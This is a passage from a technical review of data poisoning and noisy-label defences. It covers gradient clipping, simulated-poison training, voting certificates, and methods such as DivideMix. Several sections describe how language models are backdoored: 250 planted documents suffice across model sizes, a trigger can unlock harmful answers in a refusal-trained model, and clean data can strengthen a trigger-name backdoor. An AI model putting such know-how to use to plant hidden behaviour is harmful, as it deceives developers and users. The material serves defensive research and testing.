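Attack success depends heavily on how the victim trains. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) ran every attack and defence in one common framework because attacks are hard to compare across set-ups, a problem for which they cite work by Schwarzschild and colleagues. Even within that framework, one attack succeeded in every trial when the victim retrained only the last layer of a network, but in 80% of trials when the victim retrained all the layers.

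In many attacks, the attacker also trains a stand-in for the victim's network and adjusts the planted images until they work on it. If the victim trains differently, the adjustments no longer work. Geiping and colleagues point out that almost any change could have this effect, including new data augmentation, another learning rate or another optimiser. Adding dropout or weight averaging is also such a change. Attack success might therefore fall from 90% to 40% because the technique resists planted examples, or merely because the attacker prepared for a network without it.

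To tell these apart, the attacker has to develop the attack on a network trained with the defence. Geiping and colleagues tested their own method this way, retraining the attacker's network with the same defence and settings. They also tried a more elaborate attack that imitated the defence while adjusting the images, but it was weaker. Since a more complicated attack isn't always a stronger test, it is worth trying several.

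### Limiting the pull of each example

Hong and colleagues tested a defence that acts on gradients. It borrows a training method from privacy research that limits how much a model can depend on any one example. For a batch of B examples with gradients gᵢ, each update uses

(1/B) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise].

The method first clips gradients, shortening any longer than C, then adds random noise in proportion to C. It doesn't need to identify the planted examples.

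Gradient clipping worked reasonably well against scattered errors. When examples with randomly flipped labels, equal in number to 40% of the clean data, were added to the training set, a simple classifier that separates dresses from coats lost 2.8% of its clean accuracy without clipping and 1.1% with it. Clipping also worked against attacks that used a single planted example. In a classifier of shopping records, it reduced the attack's success rate from 47% to 9%, and the classifier lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clipping alone reduced the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the network lost almost half of its accuracy. Adding noise to the clipped gradients reduced that loss to 15% and gave about the same protection.

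Planting several examples largely defeated the clipping. On the shopping records, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time at every clipping level, though the average number of examples it needed rose from about 1.1 to 5.4. Clipping limits the size of each gradient but not their sum, so with C = 1, one planted example can add at most 1 to the total, while five whose gradients point the same way can add 5. Heavy noise reduced the success rate to 7%, but the classifier lost about three-quarters of its accuracy.

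Clipping failed when the planted examples were extremely consistent. Hong and colleagues tried a strong indiscriminate attack whose 4,320 planted images contained only three distinct pictures, one of them repeated 3,970 times. The plain classifier lost 17.8% of its accuracy, and the classifier with the tightest clipping they report for this attack lost 21.7%. They call the attack unrealistic, and a search for duplicates would certainly find it, but it shows that limiting the effect of each example achieves little when thousands of them push the model in the same direction.

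### Training on simulated poisons

Geiping and colleagues adapted adversarial training to poisoning. Their version perturbs some images to make the network misclassify others:

1. Divide each batch at random into "poisons" and "targets".
2. Choose a false label for the targets.
3. Run a few steps of a known attack, which alters the poisons so that training on them would push the targets towards the false label.
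4. Train on both groups with their original labels.

Each training batch includes a new simulated attack, and the network learns to classify the targets correctly despite it. The table compares this defence with others on CIFAR-10 under two attacks. In one, the attacker slightly alters 1% of the training images so that the network's internal features for them resemble those of a chosen target, and the victim retrains only the last layer. In the other, the attacker puts a small logo on 5% of the images as a backdoor trigger.

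| Defence | Altered images: attack success | Clean accuracy | Logo: attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 79.7% | 91.7% |
| Filter (spectral signatures) | 0% | 92.1% | 83.9% | 77.4% |
| Filter (activation clustering) | 0% | 91.3% | 86.8% | 80.4% |
| Clipping with noise | 85% | 69.8% | 94.4% | 69.2% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 5% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Training on simulated poisons | 10% | 88.6% | 25.6% | 91.2% |

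The two filters remove training images whose internal features look unusual. They stopped the first attack completely with almost no downside, but failed against the logo, even though Geiping and colleagues configured them with the exact number of planted images. Testing a filter only on the first attack would therefore have overstated how well it protects against planted images.

Training on simulated poisons gave useful protection against both attacks, but the two columns show results for different versions of this defence. The version used against the logo pasted a patch from one training image onto another, as in CutMix. Pasting patches of random noise instead lowered the logo's success rate only to 66%, but cut that of a noise-like trigger from 70% to 30%, so the simulated attack evidently has to resemble the real one. In the last-layer setting, the defence increased training time from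 8 to 40 minutes.

The result was even better for networks trained from scratch, where an attack that succeeded in 90% of trials on an undefended network succeeded in none on a defended one. But each of these figures comes from 20 trials, and zero successes in 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

### Guarantees by voting

Unlike the defences described so far, certified methods come with a guarantee against new attacks, because they prove that a given number of planted examples can't change a prediction. A common one splits the training data into separate parts called shards, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote of their predictions.

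Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, give the usual condition. They assume the worst, that one planted example lets the attacker dictate the vote of the model trained on its shard. Each corrupted model can then move one vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If V₁ and V₂ are their vote counts, k planted examples can't change the answer as long as

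V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

With 100 models, of which 70 answer "stop" and 30 "speed limit", the lead is 40 and the answer is safe against 19 planted examples. Fifty planted examples spread over the shards could still change it. The guarantee covers one prediction at a time and ensures only that the planted examples don't change it, so a prediction that would have been wrong with clean training data stays wrong.

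For language models, Ghitu and Wicker distinguish protection against any change in the text from protection against one particular harmful output. Suppose 60 of 100 models predict "add" as the next word, 38 predict "mix" and 2 predict a dangerous word. An attacker might replace "add" with "mix" by controlling 11 models, but would need to control 32 to make the dangerous word win, because that word must overtake both of the others. The first change may be harmless, so a guarantee that counts every altered word as a failure understates how safe the model is.

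Splitting the data and voting also reduced the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. However, many models have to run for every word, and Ghitu and Wicker describe the delay as an unsolved problem. Each model also trains on only a fraction of the data. The guarantee applies to this kind of prediction ensemble but not to averaging the models' weights, since one corrupted model can shift an average by any amount.

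### A fixed number of documents can be enough

Developers often describe poisoning by the share of the data that an attacker controls, which is sensible for some kinds of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, found that the general quality of language models falls steadily as the poisoned share ε grows. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text was approximately C · εᵃ, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They didn't measure backdoors.

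For backdoors, the number of planted examples seems to matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

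Training for a single pass doesn't protect against a backdoor, because a model trained once on each of 250 planted documents is still trained on the same pattern 250 times. Clean text also does little to weaken the pattern, because it doesn't contain the trigger and so provides no training signal against the planted response.

Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of planted examples when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. In separate pretraining tests, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor slowly, at a rate that depended on how the planted text had been spread over the batches.

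### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Clean data can even help the attacker, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show most simply with MNIST in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned a small network that already recognised all ten digits on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network then classified 9.8% of test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7" when they carried the patch, although these digits had never carried it in training. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised the figure to 60.5%. Adding the same number of images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the size of the dataset did not cause the rise.

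Without the added images, the network could blame either the patch or the shapes of the digits 0 to 4 for the label "7". The added images rule out the shapes and leave only the patch. (The patch worked on the digits 0 to 4 themselves with or without the clean images, so these mainly helped the backdoor to spread.)

A language model showed a larger effect. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model trained on another model's output can pick up some of its tendencies even from unrelated text. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. After the researchers mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never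 when it mentioned other names. Training on only the original 5,000 lists for as many steps as the larger mixture had no such effect.

Regularisation is part of their explanation. In the planted data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together. A penalty on the weights favours crediting the task, because it is the larger feature and needs a smaller weight. Clean examples of the same task show that the task alone doesn't produce the behaviour, which shifts the credit to the name. In their regression model, the share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger does is

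L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of planted and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The penalty acts like a extra examples of the task without the behaviour and c extra examples of the trigger without it. With 5,000 planted examples and their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% with no clean data, 37% with 1,000 matching clean examples and 76% with 100,000.

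A penalty ten times as strong would multiply a and c by ten and lower the last figure to 24%. Strong weight decay therefore weakens the trigger in this model, but it would also weaken any legitimate feature that is equally small and common. The runs with number lists used no weight decay, so they don't test this prediction.

Fine-tuning a model on a suspicious batch of data alone and finding nothing wrong doesn't show that the batch is safe to mix with the rest. The choice of optimiser can hide the problem too. When Clarke and colleagues trained another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, with plain SGD instead of the more usual AdamW, the German backdoor never appeared. Removing the names from all the prompts also eliminated it. Stripping out tags and templates that identify the source of each example might therefore help, though it can't remove a trigger that nobody has noticed.

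### Evidence on dropout, normalisation and averaging

Dropout has the most direct test here of the three techniques, and it did badly in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Clarke and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.05 in their runs with number lists, and the models still learned the backdoor. They didn't compare those runs with stronger dropout, so the result shows only that light dropout didn't prevent it. The dropout software also has to be trustworthy. *Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) shows that someone who secretly controls which units it switches off can sabotage training without touching the data.

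The evidence on weight averaging comes mainly from merging separately trained models, and says little about averaging the checkpoints of one run.

The evidence on batch and layer normalisation is mostly indirect. Batch normalisation favours features that rarely vary, which is a reason to expect it to help a trigger, but the experiments on that preference didn't use a realistic attack. Hong et al. and Geiping et al. compared clipping, filters, augmentation and adversarial training, but didn't isolate the effect of normalisation or averaging. A trainer who wants to rely on any of these techniques against an attacker would need to measure its effect in their own training set-up.

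### A minimum test

The test needs a copy of the training data, and nobody should deploy the models that come out of it.

1. **Plant known examples in the full dataset.** Record which ones they are, and keep all the clean data in place, since a test on the planted examples alone can miss a backdoor. Use at least one trigger that many examples share. If particular inputs need protection, such as one customer's transactions, add a targeted attack on those.
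2. **Vary the number.** Try, say, 10, 50, 250 and 1,000 planted examples, with and without the technique and with several seeds. Clipping raised the number of examples an attacker needed about fivefold without preventing the attack, and a test at a single budget could have reported that as complete success or complete failure.
3. **Measure attack success on new inputs that carry the trigger.** Leave out inputs whose true label is the attacker's label. Run the same inputs through a model trained without planted examples, because it will also give the attacker's label now and then. Inputs with a similar but different trigger show how specific the backdoor is.
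4. **Report clean accuracy beside attack success.** If dropout lowers attack success from 95% to 60% and accuracy from 92% to 84%, compare it with an earlier checkpoint of the plain run that also has 84% accuracy. That checkpoint may be just as resistant.
5. **Let the attacker prepare for the defence.** If the attack adjusts its examples on a stand-in network, train that network with the same dropout rate, normalisation, averaging and learning-rate schedule as the real one. If it uses a fixed trigger, try larger and smaller triggers and spread the planted examples differently over the batches. Keep the highest attack success that any version achieves at each budget, and compare that with the highest achieved against the undefended model.

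A backdoor test can use a thousand triggered inputs on each model, which measures its success rate precisely. A targeted attack yields only one success or failure per training run, so twenty runs give a standard error of about 11 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. With so few runs, a fall from 60% to 45% could easily be chance.

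## Combining the techniques and knowing when they are not enough

Weight averaging combines easily with the other techniques because it doesn't change how the network is trained. Dropout and batch normalisation can interfere with each other because dropout makes activations vary more during training than when the network is in use.

### Why dropout upsets BN

Take one unit whose activation x has a mean of c and a variance of v. With keep probability q and the usual scaling, dropout leaves the mean at c during training but raises the variance to

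(c² + v)/q − c².

A BN layer directly after the dropout stores this larger variance. In use, dropout is off and the variance is only v, so BN divides by too large a number. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, measure the mismatch by the ratio of the two variances:

v / ((c² + v)/q − c²).

When c is 0, the ratio is q. At q = 0.5, the variance BN uses is twice the actual variance, and the spread of the normalised activations is 29% too small. If c and v are both 1 at the same q, the ratio falls to a third and the spread is 42% too small. The errors can build up from layer to layer.

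Most designs put a layer of weights between dropout and BN, so each input to BN is a weighted sum of many units. The random effects of dropout partly cancel in that sum, while the signal the units share does not. The mismatch is therefore smaller in wide layers. On CIFAR-10, a drop rate of 0.5 in this position lowered the error of a wide ResNet from 3.97% to 3.81% but raised the error of DenseNet, a narrower network, from 4.72% to 5.63%.

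Dropout directly before BN did much more harm, raising DenseNet's error on CIFAR-100 from 22.58% to 31.45%. Recomputing BN's statistics with dropout off brought the error down to 26.98%, so the wrong statistics account for about half of the increase. The rest probably comes from dropping so many units in a narrow network.

The usual remedy is to put dropout after the last BN layer, just before the output layer. When Li, Chen and colleagues tested this, most errors changed by only a few tenths of a point, and the largest improvement was 0.7 points. They used clean labels, so the benefit could be larger with wrong labels. But dropout in one late layer doesn't prevent the earlier layers from learning to identify individual images, and networks with dropout only on their fully connected layers have fitted completely random labels.

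Researchers have also tried multiplying each activation by 1 + u, where u is drawn uniformly between −β and β. For activations with zero mean, the ratio of test variance to training variance is then 3/(3 + β²). This is 0.997 at β = 0.1, compared with 0.9 for dropout at a rate of 0.1. The uniform noise shifts the variance less mainly because it is weaker. For both kinds of noise the ratio is 1/(1 + s), where s is the variance of the random factor, so uniform noise as strong as dropout would cause the same mismatch.

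*Batch Normalization and Dropout Regularization in Training Deep Neural Networks with Label Noise* (Rusiecki, 2022) tested batch normalisation (BN) and dropout together on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The preliminary results suggested that the combination can make networks more robust to wrong labels. Dropout might offset some of the extra memorisation that Doan and colleagues found with BN, even if BN's stored statistics are slightly off.

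Anyone who combines all three techniques should choose the averaged weights first, turn dropout off, and then recompute the batch normalisation statistics. Layer normalisation stores no statistics, so it doesn't need the last step.

### A plan for 50,000 images

Suppose a trainer has 50,000 labelled images, an image network with BN, and no idea how many labels are wrong.

1. **Estimate the error rate.** Check 400 random labels by hand. If 60 are wrong, the rate is 15%, give or take 3.5 points (a 95% margin), so between 5,750 and 9,250 labels in the whole set are probably wrong. Note the true class of each one. If 30 of the 60 are trucks labelled "automobile", methods designed for random errors are a poor match.
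2. **Build a trusted set.** Check another 1,600 labels, correct the errors, and keep all 2,000 images out of training. Use half to choose settings and half for one final test. About 300 of these images will have had wrong labels. Keep a record of those labels, to check later whether the network has learned the annotators' habits.
3. **Plant known errors.** Give 500 of the other 48,000 images random false labels to measure memorisation.
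4. **Train a baseline.** Try three learning rates with one seed, then run the best with two more seeds. Keep several EMAs in every run, and choose the best epoch for each on the trusted images. From a checkpoint near the best average in each of the three runs, branch off a short run in which the learning rate falls to zero, to see whether averaging adds anything.
5. **Change one thing at a time.** Test weight decay, then dropout after the last BN layer. For each, try three strengths at two learning rates with one seed, and repeat the best setting with two more.
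6. **Apply a stopping rule.** Keep a change only if it beats the best baseline checkpoint or average by at least two points over three seeds. If two networks differ in which 10% of images they get right, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about one point on 1,000 images. More seeds won't remove this error, because they all use the same images. If neither change passes, stop tuning. If both pass, test them together.

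| Stage | Full runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline learning rates | 3 |
| Two more baseline seeds | 2 |
| Averaging | 0, plus three short runs |
| Weight decay | 8 |
| Dropout | 8 |
| Both changes together | 3 |
| **Total** | **24** |

At an hour per run, this takes about a day on one graphics processor. If the best version still isn't accurate enough on the trusted images, a method designed for wrong labels is more likely to help than another sweep.

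### Finding the wrong labels and removing them

Removing wrong labels lets the trainer keep the same network and training method. But wrong labels are hard to find, because once a network has memorised them, their loss is low, like that of correct labels.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, get around this by using the pattern of each example's gradient and ignoring its size. Their audit works as follows:

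1. For each training image, compute the gradient for some of the weights in the last four blocks of the network, take absolute values and rescale them to add up to 1.
2. Average these patterns over all the images with the same recorded label.
3. Find the other class whose average is most similar to the image's pattern, and recompute the pattern as if that class were the label.
4. Flag the image if its pattern fits the new label better than it fitted the old one.

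The gradient shrinks as the model fits a label, but the rescaling removes that effect. An image of a cat labelled "dog" produces the activations of a cat but the error signal of a dog, so it matches neither class well until the label is changed to "cat".

Researchers fine-tuned pretrained image networks until the networks had fitted nearly all the wrong labels, then retrained them without the flagged images. Test accuracy rose in all 22 settings with noisy labels, by 11.5 points on average. Removing the same number of random images changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction.

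Confident learning is an older method that trains several models on different parts of the data and checks each label against the predictions of a model that never saw it. Li, Fan and colleagues compared it with the audit in 11 settings. Retraining gave 90.3% accuracy after confident learning and 90.2% after the audit, while removing the images with the highest loss gave 85.8%. Confident learning needed four extra training runs, about 23 minutes in all, while the audit took 14 seconds for 5,000 images.

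The audit finds obvious errors more easily than plausible ones. On CIFAR-100N, it caught 54% of the wrong labels that named an unrelated class but only 28% of those that named a similar one. Its suggested corrections were right for a median of 73% of the wrong labels, so it is safer to remove flagged images or have a person check them than to relabel them automatically. With 7,500 wrong labels, the audit would flag about 5,400 images if it performed as it did on the single-annotator labels in CIFAR-10N. A person could check them in 15 hours at ten seconds each.

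An early checkpoint can be used to estimate the error rate with even less effort. After two epochs, the fine-tuned network's predictions differed from 17.7% of the labels in a set where 16.5% were wrong, but after 40 epochs they differed from only 0.1%. The early network's predictions also differed from 8.8% of the clean CIFAR-100 labels, so the estimate should be compared with a hand-checked sample.

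### Robust losses

Cross-entropy pulls hardest on the labels that the network finds least likely, which include most wrong ones early in training. Generalised cross-entropy, which Brown, Schifferer and DiPietro (2021), in *Robust Temporal Ensembling for Learning with Noisy Labels*, use as part of their method, is

(1 − pᵏ)/k,

where p is the probability that the network gives the recorded label and k is a setting between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by pᵏ. With k = 0.7, a label that the network gives a probability of 90% keeps 93% of its pull, while one at 1% keeps only 4%.

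Some robust losses come with a proof. If the loss L adds up to a constant over all K possible labels, symmetric noise at rate ρ changes the expected loss to

(1 − ρK/(K − 1)) · L + a constant.

The same model therefore has the lowest expected loss with and without noise, as long as ρ is below (K − 1)/K. The same limit applied to ranking models on noisy validation labels. The proof covers averages over unlimited data, so a network can still memorise a finite training set.

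*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) shows the practical limits of robust losses. On CIFAR-100 and its human-labelled version, the accuracy of two existing robust losses rose quickly but later levelled off or fell in several settings. When 40% of CIFAR-10's affected labels were moved to a similar class, generalised cross-entropy reached 72.8%, slightly below ordinary cross-entropy at 73.6%. A loss can also resist labels too strongly. One reached only 29.5% on clean CIFAR-100, compared with 71.4% for cross-entropy.

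The researchers' own losses did better, and one raised accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10N labels from 61.8% to 82.0% with a small eight-layer network. Robust losses add almost no computing time per step, but their settings need a few tuning runs.

### Early-learning regularisation and averaged teachers

Liu and colleagues turned their account of early learning into a defence. Early-learning regularisation (ELR) keeps a running average t of the network's past predictions for each image and adds a penalty to the cross-entropy:

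λ · log(1 − Σ pₖtₖ),

where the sum runs over the classes and λ sets the strength. The penalty falls as the current predictions p come closer to a confident t.

Suppose a picture of a frog is labelled "ship", and both p and t give 0.9 to "frog" and 0.1 to "ship". The cross-entropy gradient for the "frog" score is +0.9, which pushes the score down. With λ = 3, the penalty contributes −1.2. The total is −0.3, so training pushes the "frog" score up despite the wrong label.

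The basic version only needs to store one list of probabilities per image, about 2 MB in total for 50,000 images and ten classes. A stronger version, ELR+, trains two networks and uses averaged weights to produce the targets. It takes more than twice as much compute to train.

A network that produces targets in this way is called a teacher. Brown and colleagues use an EMA of the weights as the teacher and train the ordinary network to match the teacher's predictions on several distorted copies of each image. They combine this with a robust loss and don't filter any labels. The teacher adds a forward pass to each step, and every distorted copy adds a forward and a backward pass. With 80% of the training labels wrong, their network averaged 13.5% error on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 26.9% for standard training on clean labels.

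Both approaches depend on the early predictions being right, so they would reinforce a mistake that most annotators make.

### Co-teaching and DivideMix

Co-teaching trains two networks on the same batches. Each passes the examples with the lowest losses to the other network for its next update. With a batch of 128 and an estimated error rate of 15%, each passes on 109 examples. The networks start from different random weights, so one may filter out errors that the other would have kept. Training takes about twice as much computing as training one network, and the trainer needs an estimate of the error rate.

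Co-teaching wastes the images it rejects. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, keep those images but discard their labels:

1. Train two networks normally for a short warm-up, ten epochs on CIFAR-10.
2. For each network, fit two overlapping bell curves to the losses of all the images. The probability w that an image belongs to the low-loss curve is its estimated chance of having a correct label.
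3. Give each network the division made by the other. Images with w above 0.5 keep their labels, and the rest become unlabelled.
4. Replace each kept label y with w·y + (1 − w)·p, where p is the network's own prediction. For unlabelled images, use the average prediction of both networks.
5. Make these new labels more confident, blend random pairs of images and their labels, and train on the blends. Repeat from step 2 every epoch.

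If an image labelled "ship" has w = 0.6 and the network gives "frog" 90% and "ship" 10%, the new label is 64% ship and 36% frog. Step 5 changes this to 76% ship and 24% frog.

With 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, DivideMix reached 94.6% accuracy, while ordinary training peaked at 79.4% and ended at 57.9%. DivideMix took 5.2 hours to train, compared with 4.3 for a later version of co-teaching. Using one network instead of two lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, so someone with little computing power could start with one network.

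DivideMix works only if the losses form two groups. When the label errors are consistent, the network can fit them during the warm-up, leaving nearly all the losses low. A penalty on confident predictions helps, but DivideMix reached only 55.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels moved to similar classes, compared with 74.6% at 50% symmetric noise.

*CrossSplit* (Kim, Baratin and colleagues, 2023) trains each network on half of the labels and corrects each label using the network that trains on the other half, instead of sorting images into two groups. The correcting network could have memorised the label only during a short warm-up on all the data. CrossSplit reached 76.8% in the setting where DivideMix reached 55.1%. But if the same annotator habit appears in both halves, each network can learn it from its own half.

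| Method | Extra computing | What it assumes about the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Audit and retraining | Minutes, plus one run | Wrong labels look unlike their recorded class |
| Confident learning | Several runs, plus retraining | Models trained on other examples don't repeat them |
| Robust loss | Little, apart from tuning | The true label is the most common |
| ELR | A small store of predictions | The network learns them late |
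| Averaged teacher | A forward pass per step, plus two passes for each distorted copy | The network learns them late |
| Co-teaching | About double | They have high losses, and their rate is roughly known |
| DivideMix | More than double | Their losses form a separate group |
| CrossSplit | More than double | The two halves don't share them |

### The best results on human labels

*XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent score on the worst CIFAR-10N labels, 96.4%. XMix also reached 74.2% on CIFAR-100N, just behind an earlier method, LSL, at 74.5%. An EMA alone scored about ten points lower on both datasets. The best recent robust loss on CIFAR-100N, from *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025), reached 62.2% at its best epoch.

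XMix builds on ProMix, another method that selects images whose labels are probably correct. XMix uses a separate pretrained network to find the ten images most similar to each training image. When an image's label is probably correct, XMix also accepts similar images with the same label, and it guesses missing labels from the predictions for an image's neighbours. These additions raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 90% symmetric noise from 42.9% to 68.0%. With human labels, they added only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10N and 0.4 on CIFAR-100N, perhaps because people give similar images the same wrong label. XMix trains two networks for 600 epochs, which takes at least six times the computation of one ordinary 200-epoch run.

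Published scores for the same method can differ greatly. Li, Lu and colleagues list DivideMix at 71.1% on CIFAR-100N, but *Leveraging Dissimilarity Invariance as a Robust Anchor for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) lists it at 55.2%. The ranking of methods can also change with the dataset. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) reports that several methods that do well on synthetic noise do worse on Animal-10N's real annotation errors. A trainer should therefore run the chosen method on the trusted images from the plan before training with a full set of seeds.

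### What to try first

| Corruption | First thing to try | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric label noise | Keep several EMAs and choose the best on validation data | The chosen average fits planted false labels almost as often as correct ones |
| Human label noise | Do the same with hand-checked labels, then audit the training labels | The network repeats annotators' mistakes on images it never saw |
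| Scattered damage to inputs | Remove images with extreme activations after looking at them, retrain, and recompute BN statistics on checked images | Stored and fresh BN statistics still give very different accuracy |
| Damage that predicts the label | Remove the mark, or balance the classes within each source | Predictions change when someone adds the mark to a clean image |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | Retune weight decay on trusted data | Error on trusted data stays high at every strength |
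| Targeted poisoning | Search for near-copies of the inputs that need protection | Planted test copies still change the prediction |
| Backdoor | Exclude suspect sources, or train on simulated poisons | Inputs with a planted test trigger get the attacker's label more often than they do from a clean model |
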